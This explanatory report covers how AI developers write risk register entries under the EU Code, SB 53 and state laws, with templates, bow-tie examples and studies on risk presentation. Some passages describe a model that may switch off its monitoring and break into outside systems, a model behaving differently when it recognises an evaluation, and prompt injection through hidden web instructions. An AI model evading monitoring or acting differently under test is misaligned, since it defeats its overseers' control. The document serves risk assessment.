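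The company must still justify how its tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. It must also allow a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate a model's abilities and safeguards that attackers get around. A thorough justification would supply the link between test results and harm that Ziosi and colleagues found missing from the 2025 frameworks.

### Where the information goes

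A signatory records this material in at least two documents. The framework contains the tiers, the safeguards for each, and estimates of when the company will reach the next tier. The Model Report contains the risk modelling results and risk estimates. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place (roughly, residual risk) to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities (roughly, inherent risk).

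The AI Office receives both documents, and the only redactions allowed are those that national security law requires in the Model Report. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The Code doesn't list scenarios among the required contents of either document. But the Model Report must describe the results of risk identification, and the AI Office could reasonably argue that those results include scenarios.

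The Code also doesn't require a separate owner for each risk. Measure 8.1 requires companies to allocate responsibility across their levels of management. They can do this by having senior executives own the risks and delegate to managers who each oversee part of the business, such as a research domain or a product.

The structure is strictest after something has gone wrong. Under Measure 9.2, a report on a serious incident must give the harm and the victims, the chain of events that led to it, and a root cause analysis covering any safeguards that failed. After an attack on a hospital, a company would therefore have to write down the cause, the event and the consequence separately. Before the attack, an entry as thin as this invented one might be enough:

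| Part of the Code | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Risk (Measure 2.1) | Cyber offence |
| Scenario (2.2) | Criminals use the model to attack a hospital. |
| Risk model (3.3) | The model finds a flaw, the criminals exploit it, and they lock the hospital's records. |
| Estimate (3.4) | "Moderate" |
| Tier not yet reached (4.1) | The model solves hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. |

No patient appears in the entry. The AI Office could still reject it, because "appropriate" and "state of the art" set a standard, though not a format, and signatories have agreed to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on manipulation scenarios, among other things, and may make the standard clearer.

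### California's SB 53

California's law has a more exact definition of the harm but asks for less analysis of each risk. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to" either of two results. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must be "arising from a single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

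- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acts without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "arising from a single incident" almost certainly apply to deaths and injuries as well as to property damage, although they come directly after the property damage. The list of things the model must do is part of the same phrase, so if the phrase applied only to property, any deaths that a model contributed to would count, whatever the model had done. The law firm Goodwin reads it the same way. A model that helped with ten separate attacks, each killing six people, would therefore not meet the definition on deaths alone, even though 60 people had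 died in total.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also lists three exclusions: risks from publicly accessible information, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The first works somewhat like a baseline for marginal risk, because a company does not have to count risks from information people could already find publicly.

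California's law sets much lower thresholds than some companies' own definitions. An incident that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under the law but fall far short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company that screens risks only against its own definition could therefore miss some that the law covers.

The definition contains a cause, an event and a consequence, but the law doesn't require companies to describe each risk in that form. A company's framework must describe, among other things, how it incorporates national and international standards, assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and protects its model weights (the files that make up a trained model). It must also describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company must later summarise its risk assessments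 and their results in the transparency report for each new model.

METR notes that a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This makes published commitments more credible, but it may also discourage precise ones, because a promise to "consider serious cyber risks" is much harder to break than a promise to test for a named scenario before every release.

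### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act covers the same catastrophic risks as SB 53. According to METR, it requires a more detailed framework and gives companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The New York State Senate's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), also has a section on rulemaking authority, so regulators could conceivably set a more exact format later.

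From 1 January 2028, Illinois' SB 315 requires companies to have a framework and to hire an independent auditor annually. The framework must cover mitigations, internal governance and risks from the company's own use of its models, among other topics, and companies must update it every year (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits required by the Illinois law as safety audits, the first that any state has required. METR's reading is narrower and fits the statute better. The auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework and published its transparency reports, but the law does not require the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. An auditor could therefore approve a company that followed a framework that describes risks only loosely.

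The audit still adds to the record, because the auditor must write a report that explains any material deviations from the law's requirements, recommends corrections and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. Auditors will also need evidence that assessments took place, which gives companies a reason to keep dated records of them.

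Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws amount to a de facto national standard. If so, most large developers will probably write one framework for all three states, and will have a strong incentive to make it meet EU requirements too.

### A sample framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written as the policy of an imaginary developer, to show what such a document could look like. The August 2025 version draws mainly on the EU Code, and the November version adds material from SB 53. METR warns that the text may not fully comply with either.

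The sample repeats the Code's descriptions of the four specified risks almost word for word and leaves most of their gaps unfilled. Its tiers are far more precise. A model reaches the first cyber tier when it can solve, with 50 per cent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The November version adds a second tier at 40 hours. Each tier is followed by a short account of the harm that could result, such as damage to critical infrastructure, but the sample doesn't estimate how likely or how large that harm would be.

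METR's tier for chemical and biological weapons covers those capable of causing more than 100 deaths. A weapon that could kill 80 people would fall below this tier but could still meet California's definition. METR leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are extremely hard to obtain. Because the sample gives these reasons, readers can tell that METR considered both risks.

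The August version has a row of dots where the tier for harmful manipulation should be. Below it, METR lists safeguards such as a policy against manipulative uses. A company that copied this part would know which safeguards to use but not at what point it had to use them.

The same version also contains example scenarios, which have the fullest structure. In one, an AI system finds flaws in power grid networks and attacks several substations at once. Major population centres lose power for more than a week, and the damage comes to "$X billion", a figure the company would have to fill in. The biological scenario ends earlier, when someone with basic knowledge has developed a dangerous pathogen but not yet released it.

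METR notes that the framework doesn't have to include the scenarios. A company could therefore publish a framework that meets the Code's requirements for that document but leaves out the clearest accounts of who might be harmed and how.

The November version covers California's list of crimes by adding one criterion for selecting further risks, namely whether the model's conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This is efficient, but it brings in a whole class of risks without describing any of them.

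### Whether any rule requires a register

None of these rules requires a risk register by name or a cause-event-consequence statement for each risk. Measure 10.1 of the EU Code requires companies to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessments, but they can do this without a register, because they may leave the information in different places and compile it only when the AI Office asks. This fits poorly with one of the Code's recitals, which warns that information about the run-up to an incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns what happened.

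A register would still be a convenient way to meet several of the duties. The Code requires a changelog, with a version number and date, for each update to a framework or Model Report. Companies must also update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Both tasks are easier for a company that already has a dated row for each risk than for one that has to search through old emails and test results.

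An entry written for both the EU and the American states also needs more detail than a topic heading gives. If criminals direct a model throughout an attack on a hospital network, the attack could count as cyber offence in the EU but would probably fall outside SB 53, which covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the model runs the attack alone, SB 53 could apply only if a single incident could do enough harm to meet its definition. The writer therefore has to record how closely people supervise the model, whether the harm comes from one incident, and how large that harm could be.

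## Writing a risk as cause, event and consequence

None of these laws gives companies a standard sentence for describing a risk, but project managers and auditors have several to choose from. One of the simplest comes from the British risk consultant David Hillson. Hillson (2000), in *Project risks*, proposed a template that reads, slightly shortened:

*As a result of [definite cause], [uncertain event] may occur, leading to [effect on objectives].*

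His first example is a project that has to use new hardware. Because the hardware is new, unexpected errors may appear when engineers connect it to the rest of the system, and these would push the project over budget. The new hardware is a fact, the errors are uncertain, and the overspend depends on the errors.

Keeping the parts separate helps the team decide what to do. If the team records the errors as the risk, it can build a prototype, run more checks or bring in experienced staff. If it records "new hardware", there may be no action it can take, because the project requires that hardware. If it records "overspending", it still doesn't know what to prevent.

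Hillson meant the template mainly as an aid to thinking. He suggests that if a register has only one description column, that column should contain just the event, so that nobody confuses it with the cause or the effect. This is reasonable for a project team that already knows the background, but it works less well for a safety framework, because outside readers know only what the company publishes.

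### The ISACA and Open FAIR formats

*Writing Good Risk Statements* (Power, 2014) offers a format for members of ISACA, an association for people who audit and control information systems. A risk statement in this format gives the event, then "caused by" and the causes, then "resulting in" and the consequences. The writer has to say what could happen, why it could happen and why anyone should care.

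Power gives the example of a bank that wants to keep its customers' information secure and is changing a complicated account system. Power requires an event to affect an objective directly, so the event here is a leak of customer data, and a defective change is its cause. The change itself is not the event, because nothing bad follows if it goes smoothly.

This is a looser idea of a cause than Hillson's. The bank doesn't yet know whether the change will be defective, so the entry contains two uncertainties, the defect and the leak. Under Hillson's rule, the cause would be that the bank is changing a complicated system, which is already true. His rule suits safety frameworks better because an outsider can check such a cause.

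Power is stricter about consequences. He rejects "damage to reputation" as too vague, since a company with no competitors might not suffer from it, and prefers figures such as a £500,000 fine or the loss of 6.4 per cent of customers. He also shows that the right event depends on the reader. The bank's technical staff need an entry about leaked data, but its senior executives may need one about losing market share because customers no longer trust the bank. The objective of a safety framework is to protect the public, so its entries have to follow the consequences through to the harm people suffer.

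Open FAIR, a standard for analysing information risk, uses a different format. According to a later ISACA article by the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk statement consists of a threat actor, an effect, an asset and, if relevant, a method. The actor can be a criminal, a careless employee or a natural disaster. The effect is usually a loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability or privacy. For example, a criminal gang (actor) might make a company's files (asset) unavailable (effect) with ransomware (method).

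Meta's Cyber 1 entry leaves out the attacker, which is hard to do in this format. But the format has no place for the existing condition that makes the attack possible, or for what happens to people afterwards. Most of the article's own examples add a "resulting in" clause to cover the second gap. Open FAIR defines an asset as something of value to the organisation, so a developer that applied this definition literally would record attacks on its own data but not on a hospital's.

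| | Why it could happen | What could happen | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hillson** | A fact that is true now | An uncertain event | An effect on objectives |
| **Power** | One or more causes, which may themselves be uncertain | An event that directly affects an objective | Consequences, preferably with figures |
| **Open FAIR** | No separate place, though the method covers part of it | An actor harms an asset | No separate place |

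These formats use the word "effect" differently, which can confuse anyone who combines them. Hillson uses it for the final consequence, and Open FAIR for the damage to the asset. The University of Exeter's *Risk Articulation*, a guide for staff who write register entries, has a table that places "effect" between cause and consequence. A company should therefore define its column headings before anyone fills them in.

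### A test for each part

A writer can test the cause by asking whether it is true today. Hillson looks for present-tense verbs, such as "is" and "has". If the stated cause is only a possibility, it probably belongs with the event.

The event must be uncertain, so Hillson looks for the words "may", "might" or "could". Power adds that something certain to happen is an issue, which needs managing now, and that something practically impossible, such as two meteors hitting two distant data centres at once, doesn't belong in the register.

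The consequence has to affect a stated objective and depend on the event, so it is naturally written with "would". If the harm is already happening, it is an issue rather than a risk.

Grammar isn't enough to tell a cause from an event. "The model may be able to design a virus" contains "may", but the model either has this ability today or it doesn't, and nobody has established which. The company should test the model before it treats the ability as a cause or an event.

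These tests catch three common errors. The first is recording a cause as the risk, as in "the model can write attack code". According to Hillson, a team that does this will give the entry a probability of 100 per cent, because it is a fact, and rank it above real risks that are less than certain. The team may also be unable to remove the cause, so the entry stays at the top of the list and the register looks ineffective.

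If a team records a consequence, such as "mass casualties", as the risk, it has no event to prevent. Hillson goes further, saying that effects cannot be managed because they don't exist yet. This seems too strong, since a hospital can limit the effects of an attack by keeping paper copies of its records, and he himself recommends protective measures where several risks threaten the same objective.

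The third error is to record a missing safeguard as the risk, as in "no monitoring of internal models". This is usually a cause, because the safeguard is missing now. The entry also implies that monitoring is the solution, so somebody will close it once the company installs monitoring, even though a model could still do what the monitoring was meant to catch. Asking "what might happen because this is missing?" usually identifies the event.

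### From "cyber misuse" to a full statement

Suppose a developer's draft register contains the entry "cyber misuse". The invented example below expands it into a full statement, one part at a time.

| Draft | What a reader can now check |
|---|---|
| 1. "Cyber misuse." | Only the topic |
| 2. "Criminals may use the model to attack a hospital operator." | Who attacks whom |
| 3. "A criminal group may use the model to break into a hospital operator's network and lock its patient records." | Whether the event has happened |
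| 4. Adds: "The model can find flaws in hospital software that free tools miss, and anyone with a paid account can use it." | Whether the cause is true, and what the model adds |
| 5. Adds: "Emergency patients would miss urgent treatment, and some could die." | Whether the harm is one the company has promised to prevent |
| 6. Adds: "directing the model at each stage". | How far people supervise the model |

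The finished entry reads:

*The model can find flaws in hospital software that free tools miss, and anyone with a paid account can use it. As a result, a criminal group, directing the model at each stage, may break into a hospital operator's network and lock its patient records. Emergency patients would then miss urgent treatment, and some could die.*

Draft 3 is the biggest improvement because it refers to locked records, which are much easier to recognise than the "attack" in draft 2. "Attack" could mean anything from a single fraudulent email to a complete shutdown, so two readers could disagree about whether an incident counts.

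Draft 4 includes a baseline as well as a cause. If a free tool later becomes equally good at finding these flaws, the first half of the cause stops being true and somebody has to revise the entry. The writer also needs evidence for the draft. If the company has tested the model only on practice tasks, the entry should state this and not claim that the model can break into real hospital systems.

The developer controls the second half of the cause, access through a paid account. It could check customers' identities or limit the model's most dangerous abilities to approved users. It could also act on the event by watching for accounts that seem to be preparing an attack, and on the consequence by helping hospitals keep offline copies of their records.

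The University of Exeter's guide divides actions in much the same way. Its example is a risk that skilled staff will leave because a competitor pays better and morale is falling. Engaging with staff makes departures less likely, and succession planning makes them less damaging. Better pay appears in both lists because it helps to keep existing staff and to recruit replacements.

Draft 6 adds only a few words, but they help a lawyer decide whether California's SB 53 covers the attack.

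The statement still leaves out how likely the attack is and how many patients it could affect, and the register may need separate entries for other targets. But anyone estimating the likelihood now has a definite event to assess.

### Loss of control and uncertain causes

The template works less smoothly for loss of control. A first attempt at an entry might read:

*Because the model is misaligned, it may switch off its monitoring, and people would be harmed.*

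This entry has all the required parts, but its cause fails the test because it isn't an established fact. Nobody knows whether the model has unintended aims. If the company knew that it did, it would have an issue to fix before going any further. But if the company leaves misalignment out, the entry loses the main reason for worrying.

Moving misalignment into the event doesn't fully solve the problem either. "The model may have unintended aims and switch off its monitoring" combines two uncertainties. The first is whether the model already has such aims, which better tests could help settle. The second is whether it will act on them, which depends partly on future circumstances, such as the tasks and permissions it receives. A single probability for both wouldn't show which of them the company is unsure about.

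A better approach is to put in the cause only what the company knows, including the limits of its knowledge:

*The model can edit the code that monitors it, and the company's tests cannot rule out that it has aims its developers did not intend. It may switch off the monitoring during an internal coding task and break into other organisations' systems. Those organisations would lose data or services before anyone could stop it.*

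Both parts of the cause are now facts about the present that a reader could check, because the company can list the model's permissions and describe what its tests cover. It should separately record the hypothesis that the model has unintended aims, with the date and the evidence for and against it, so that later test results lead to a revision. For example, if a new test showed that the model changes its behaviour when it recognises an evaluation, that would weaken the evidence against unintended aims, though it would not prove that the model has them.

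The consequence is harder to write. Meta's own entry ends with the failure of a safeguard. The rewritten entry adds one specific harm, a break-in, for which the Hugging Face breach is a precedent. This makes the entry easier to check but much narrower than "loss of control", and it would not cover a model that quietly sabotages safety research. A company that uses this template should probably keep the broad heading above its specific entries, so that readers don't mistake one example for the whole risk.

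The phrase "the company's tests cannot rule out" also applies to almost any model, so a careless writer could use it to justify an entry for every imaginable disaster. This entry is more than speculation because the permission to edit monitoring code gives the model a specific way to cause the event. The company could also remove that permission today, without first finding out the model's aims.

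### The Agentic Risk and Capability framework

Some organisations build their entries from standard parts instead of writing each sentence from scratch. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes one such method, the December 2025 Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. It is for organisations that use AI agents, systems that by themselves carry out tasks such as searching the web or running code. Two of the three researchers work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Singapore's national framework for agentic AI refers readers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

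Each ARC entry combines three parts:

- **An element**, which is the part of the system where the risk starts. It can be a component (such as the language model or its memory), a design feature (such as access controls) or a capability (such as running code).
- **A failure mode**, which is how things go wrong. The agent itself can fail, an outsider can manipulate it, or one of its tools can malfunction.
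- **A hazard**, which is the resulting harm. ARC has nine categories, including data breaches, fraud and danger to users.

The parts roughly match cause, event and consequence. A team can go through the combinations systematically and find risks that brainstorming would miss. Not every combination makes sense. GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* gives the example of a tool malfunction in an agent's instructions, which are not a tool.

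The method is good for finding entries, but it doesn't guarantee that they are specific. One entry covers prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them. Its element is internet access and its failure mode is external manipulation, but its hazard is recorded as "all", so a reader learns how the attack works but not who would be harmed or how badly.

ARC's draft register has 46 entries. Some titles name an event, such as "Unintended overwriting or deletion of files or data". Others name a missing safeguard, such as "Lack of input sanitisation" or "Lack of proper role-based access control for tools", and the events that could follow appear only in the description below. Without input sanitisation, for example, malicious data could reach a tool and make it run unintended commands. The register would be clearer if these titles named the events instead.

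Another entry, "Insufficient alignment of LLM behaviour", has the same problem as the first loss-of-control draft. According to its description, the large language model's (LLM's) learned objectives may not reliably match what users or the organisation want, leading to unsafe or undesired outputs. The description doesn't include what evidence would show a mismatch or how the unsafe outputs would harm anyone.

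Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry case studies support. This is a sensible way for a company deploying an ordinary web agent to shorten its list. It would be a poor rule for a frontier developer if it meant waiting for an incident, because some of the worst risks involve events that have never happened.

Two imaginary systems illustrate how an organisation would use the register. The first, a research agent, has 38 applicable risks. The organisation scores each one out of five for impact and for likelihood, and keeps the ten that reach its minimum scores. For the second, a coding agent, the same process reduces 48 applicable risks to 25. The printed register has only 46 entries, so the examples probably come from a different version.

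### One event with several causes and consequences

A single sentence usually has room for only one cause and one consequence. Farrar argues in *The Flaw in How Risks Are Framed* that every event has more than one of each. An injury at work, for example, can lead to both legal action and trouble with regulators. Farrar warns that a statement that names only one cause and one consequence will lead people to overlook the others, along with the safeguards that the other causes need.

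The objection applies to the hospital entry. Its cause includes the model and the paid accounts but not the hospital's outdated software, so a reader might think the developer's safeguards are the only ones that matter. Its consequence leaves out nearby hospitals, which would have to take the diverted patients.

Farrar's remedy is to name one event, then list all its causes and consequences, along with the controls and how well they work. A bow-tie diagram presents the same information as a picture. The event is the knot in the middle, with causes fanning out on the left and consequences on the right. Safeguards sit on the lines between them. Those on the left make the event less likely, and those on the right limit the damage. Laid out as a table, an invented bow-tie for the hospital entry would look like this:

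| Cause | Safeguard before the event | Event | Safeguard after the event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds flaws that free tools miss | A filter blocks requests for attack code | **A criminal group locks a hospital operator's patient records** | Staff use offline copies of the records | Emergency patients miss treatment |
| Anyone with a paid account can use the model | The developer checks customers' identities | | Hospitals agree in advance how to share patients | Nearby hospitals become overcrowded |
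| The hospital runs outdated software | The operator installs updates quickly | | The operator refuses to pay criminals | A ransom pays for further attacks |

The developer controls only some of the safeguards in the table. It can block requests and check identities, but the hospital operator has to update its own software.

A simple bow-tie displays the causes side by side, so a reader can't tell whether each is enough to bring about the event or whether they all have to be present. In this example, the criminals need a capable model, access to it and a flaw to exploit, so removing any one of them would stop this attack. If the criminals could also get in with a stolen password, none of the three safeguards on the left would reliably block that route. The writer should add a note about which causes work together.

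Power advises against listing every conceivable cause and consequence, because the important ones would get lost. Exeter's guide first sets out several causes and consequences around one event, then condenses them into a short title for the register. A safety framework could similarly put a short statement in the main text and support it with a fuller diagram.

### Evidence that format affects understanding

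Most advice about writing risk statements comes from practitioners' experience. The closest experiments are on security risk assessments, and they compare layouts for information that researchers have already divided into parts.

*Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, by Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, reports two studies comparing a table of risks with a diagram. The table had a row for each possible attack, and the diagram had icons for threats, weaknesses, incidents and safeguards. Students had about 40 minutes to answer 12 questions, such as which assets a particular incident could harm. In the first study, each of the 69 students used one format. In the second, each of the 83 students used both, with an online bank as one scenario and a healthcare network as the other.

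The researchers measured precision, the share of a student's answers that were correct, and recall, the share of all the correct answers that the student found. Students with the table scored higher than those with the diagram on both measures in both studies, and the gap was larger for recall. Students with the table found 89 per cent of the correct answers in the first study and 88 per cent in the second, compared with 73 and 68 per cent for those with the diagram.

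*Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* (Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, 2017) repeated the comparison with 61 professionals, who averaged more than nine years of work experience. It added a third format, a diagram with written labels in place of the icons.

| Format | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 92% | 92% |
| Diagram with written labels | 83% | 77% |
| Diagram with icons | 68% | 62% |

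The results suggest that naming each part in words helps readers. People who saw the table did clearly better on both measures than people who saw the icon diagram. The labelled diagram's advantage over the icons on recall was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study was also small, with about 20 people in each group, and the researchers had to discard five of the 12 questions because they had accidentally used the table's terms when questioning people who saw diagrams.

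These findings support putting cause, event and consequence in separate, labelled columns. They don't show that dividing a risk into those parts improves understanding, because no group was given a loose description such as "cyber misuse". Participants also only had to look up facts and relationships, which a table makes easy. No question tested whether they could judge if an entry was plausible or complete.

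Two older experiments, summarised in Labunets and colleagues' student paper, are slightly more relevant to wording. In one, participants read descriptions of software tests as a diagram, as semi-structured ordinary language or as fully structured text. Those who read the semi-structured language were faster and more accurate, possibly because the fully structured text required some training. In the other, people looking for hazards found more threats of certain kinds with a written template than with a diagram. These results favour a template that still reads like a normal sentence, although neither experiment tested Hillson's.

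Diagrams may be more useful to people producing an assessment than to those reading it. According to the study of professionals, short experiments on producing assessments had favoured diagrams, while longer ones found mixed results or no difference. A company could therefore reasonably draw a bow-tie in a workshop and publish a table. Staff preference alone isn't a good reason to choose a format, because in two earlier studies by members of that study's team, participants considered visual methods more effective even when the results were about the same.

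*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment in which people would judge whether security threats are realistic, a task closer to reviewing risk entries. Each participant would have a diagram of how data moves through the system, a language model, both or neither.

None of these experiments used an AI safety framework, and none measured whether two people reading the same risk entry would give it the same rating. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated ARC empirically. Researchers could run a direct test fairly easily by showing assessors a set of past incidents, giving half the assessors the entry "cyber misuse" and the other half the full hospital statement, and comparing how often assessors in each group agree on which incidents their entry covers.

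## Deciding how finely to divide the risks

The full statement about the hospital attack covers one kind of attacker, one way of reaching the model and one kind of victim. A company that wrote a statement this detailed for every other combination would soon have more entries than its staff could keep up to date. If it went back to "cyber misuse", it would have a single entry too broad to rate. Whoever keeps the register has to choose a level of detail in between, and that choice affects the risk estimates as well as the register's length.

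### Five ways to divide a risk

A writer can divide a risk of misuse by any of these properties:

- **Actor:** who brings about the event, such as an amateur, a criminal group or the model acting by itself.
- **Route of access:** how the actor reaches the model, such as a paid account or a stolen copy of its weights.
- **Target:** who or what the event hits, such as a hospital or a power grid.
- **Capability:** which of the model's abilities the event depends on, such as finding software flaws or writing convincing emails.
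- **Size of harm:** how bad the result is, such as ten deaths or ten thousand.

Size of harm differs from the other four because the same attack can cause a little harm or a lot. A single entry with a range of harm is usually better than two entries with the same cause and event. A legal threshold can justify separate entries. For example, a developer covered by California's SB 53 may want to separate incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people from smaller ones.

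The number of entries grows quickly because each added property multiplies it. Suppose a company distinguishes four actors, three routes and five targets. It then has 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 entries for cyberattacks alone. If it also distinguishes three capabilities, it has 180.

### When to split and when to merge

A practical rule is to split an entry when its parts need different safeguards, measurements or owners, and to merge entries that can share all three. The table applies this rule to the company's 60 entries.

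| Property | Options | What needs separate treatment | Groups left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Amateur; criminal group; hostile state; model acting alone | The same filters and account checks apply to all the people. A model acting alone needs tests of its tendencies and limits on its permissions. | 2 |
| Route | Public account; approved tester's account with fewer filters; stolen weights | Three different teams check customers, vet testers and protect the weights. | 3 |
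| Target | Hospital; bank; government department; power grid; water company | The grid and the water company run industrial equipment, which needs its own hacking test. | 2 |

The company now has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 entries, which a small team could review in an afternoon. Each merged entry should still list everything it covers, so that a reader can see that the company considered banks, for example.

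The result depends on what the company measures. If it estimates deaths separately from financial losses, it has to separate hospitals from banks again, because an attack on a bank rarely kills anyone. The targets would then form three groups, and the register would have 18 entries.

The rule is about the safeguards each part needs, which may differ from those it has. Otherwise, a company that relies on one filter for everything could merge all its entries and never notice that stolen weights need a different defence, since a thief can run the model without the filter. Ownership is the weakest of the three reasons to split, because a reorganisation can change who owns what. But if two managers share an entry and each assumes the other is handling it, splitting it is probably worth the extra row.

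### How splitting can defeat a risk limit

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company refuses to accept any entry in its risk register with more than a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year. It has 20 entries and puts each at 0.4 per cent, so every entry passes. If the entries are independent, however, the chance that none of them happens is 0.996 to the power of 20, or about 92.3 per cent, which leaves about a 7.7 per cent chance that at least one does.

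If the company had recorded all 20 as a single entry, it would have been almost eight times the limit. This can happen without dishonesty, since staff may have split the risks for good reasons and left the limit unchanged.

The company can avoid the problem by setting a limit for the whole register and dividing it among the entries. With a total limit of 1 per cent and 20 independent entries, each entry could have a limit of 0.05 per cent, which gives a combined chance of just under 1 per cent. The shares don't have to be equal, and a company might reasonably give more to the risks that are hardest to reduce.

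The entries in a real risk register are rarely independent. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The control cables for its safety systems ran too close together, and one fire damaged all five cooling systems.

An AI developer could have the same problem if all 20 entries rely on one filter and somebody bypasses it. In the extreme case, where the 20 events always happen together, the chance of at least one falls to 0.4 per cent, but the company would then face 20 disasters in the same year. If no two events could happen in the same year, the chance would be 8 per cent. A single total doesn't show this difference, so the register should also note which entries depend on the same safeguard.

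### Entries that count the same harm twice

Adding up entries also overstates the risk if they overlap. Suppose a register lists "ransomware attacks" at 2 per cent a year and "attacks on hospitals" at 1.5 per cent, and both figures include a 1 per cent chance of a ransomware attack on a hospital. The entries add up to 3.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of them happens is only 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5 per cent, ignoring the small chance of two separate attacks in a year. If each entry also has an estimate of deaths, adding the estimates counts deaths from ransomware attacks on hospitals twice.

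The two entries overlap because one divides cyberattacks by method and the other by target. The company can prevent this by dividing attacks by only one property at each level, for example first by target and then, for attacks on hospitals, by method.

Entries can also overlap when one event leads to another. A register might list both "theft of the model's weights" and "attack on a hospital using stolen weights". The theft is a step towards the attack, so adding up the harm from both entries would count the attack twice. The theft should still have its own entry, because it needs its own safeguards and owner, but its harm estimate should include only harm that the other entries leave out.

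Broad categories have the same difficulty. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) divides risks by their impact into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. The report acknowledges that a single incident often falls into several of them. It puts scammers' AI-generated imitations of senior American officials' voices under misuse and crime, but a fake video of an Irish presidential candidate withdrawing from the race under information integrity, although both were false recordings of public figures made to deceive.

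The conference's categories sort incidents by their main impact. This works for a report, but a register that used only this method would understate the risk in the other areas an incident affects. A company could count the harm once, in the main entry, and add cross-references in the other entries.

### What people miss in an incomplete list

Some of the best evidence on how people read divided risks comes from research on fault trees, which are diagrams that start with a failure and branch into its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start.

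College students saw a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six specific branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by a failed start belonged to each branch. Other students saw the tree with three of the six specific branches missing. Anyone who noticed the gaps should have added the missing branches' share to "other". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

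| Group | People | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or other engine problems | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is the sum of the shares that people with the full tree gave to "other" and to the missing branches. The students who saw an incomplete tree put most of the missing branches' share on the branches that remained. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43 per cent. Slovic and colleagues report that, in a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

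If this effect carries over to risk registers, a missing entry makes the listed risks look more important than they are and the total risk look smaller. A disclaimer that the register is incomplete may not help much, because the effect appeared even though participants were told that the listed categories probably didn't cover everything.

Later studies largely confirm the effect, though *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by an incomplete tree. Even they didn't adjust fully for what was missing. The mechanics in the earlier study, by contrast, had done almost as badly as the students.

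*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the designer to have included everything important. The experiment supported the first explanation most broadly. Unclear categories also increased the effect, but misplaced trust in the designer explained none of it.

A company could act on both findings by asking reviewers to list risks themselves before they see the register, and by stating where each category ends. It could also add an entry for risks that nobody has listed. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critical review of five public frameworks, argues that developers should estimate the chance that they fail to anticipate a dangerous capability. The estimate would be rough, and the fault-tree results suggest that staff would set it too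 low, but it would give outsiders a specific figure to question.

### Why a divided risk looks more likely

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how the tree presented the causes it did include. Adding detail to a branch had only a small effect, but splitting one branch into two made people think it more important. Similarly, describing a risk more fully in a register might barely change its rating, whereas splitting it in two might raise the combined rating even though the risk itself hasn't changed.

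The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. A person weighs the evidence that comes to mind for a description, called its support, against the support for the alternative:

*judged probability of H rather than A = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))*

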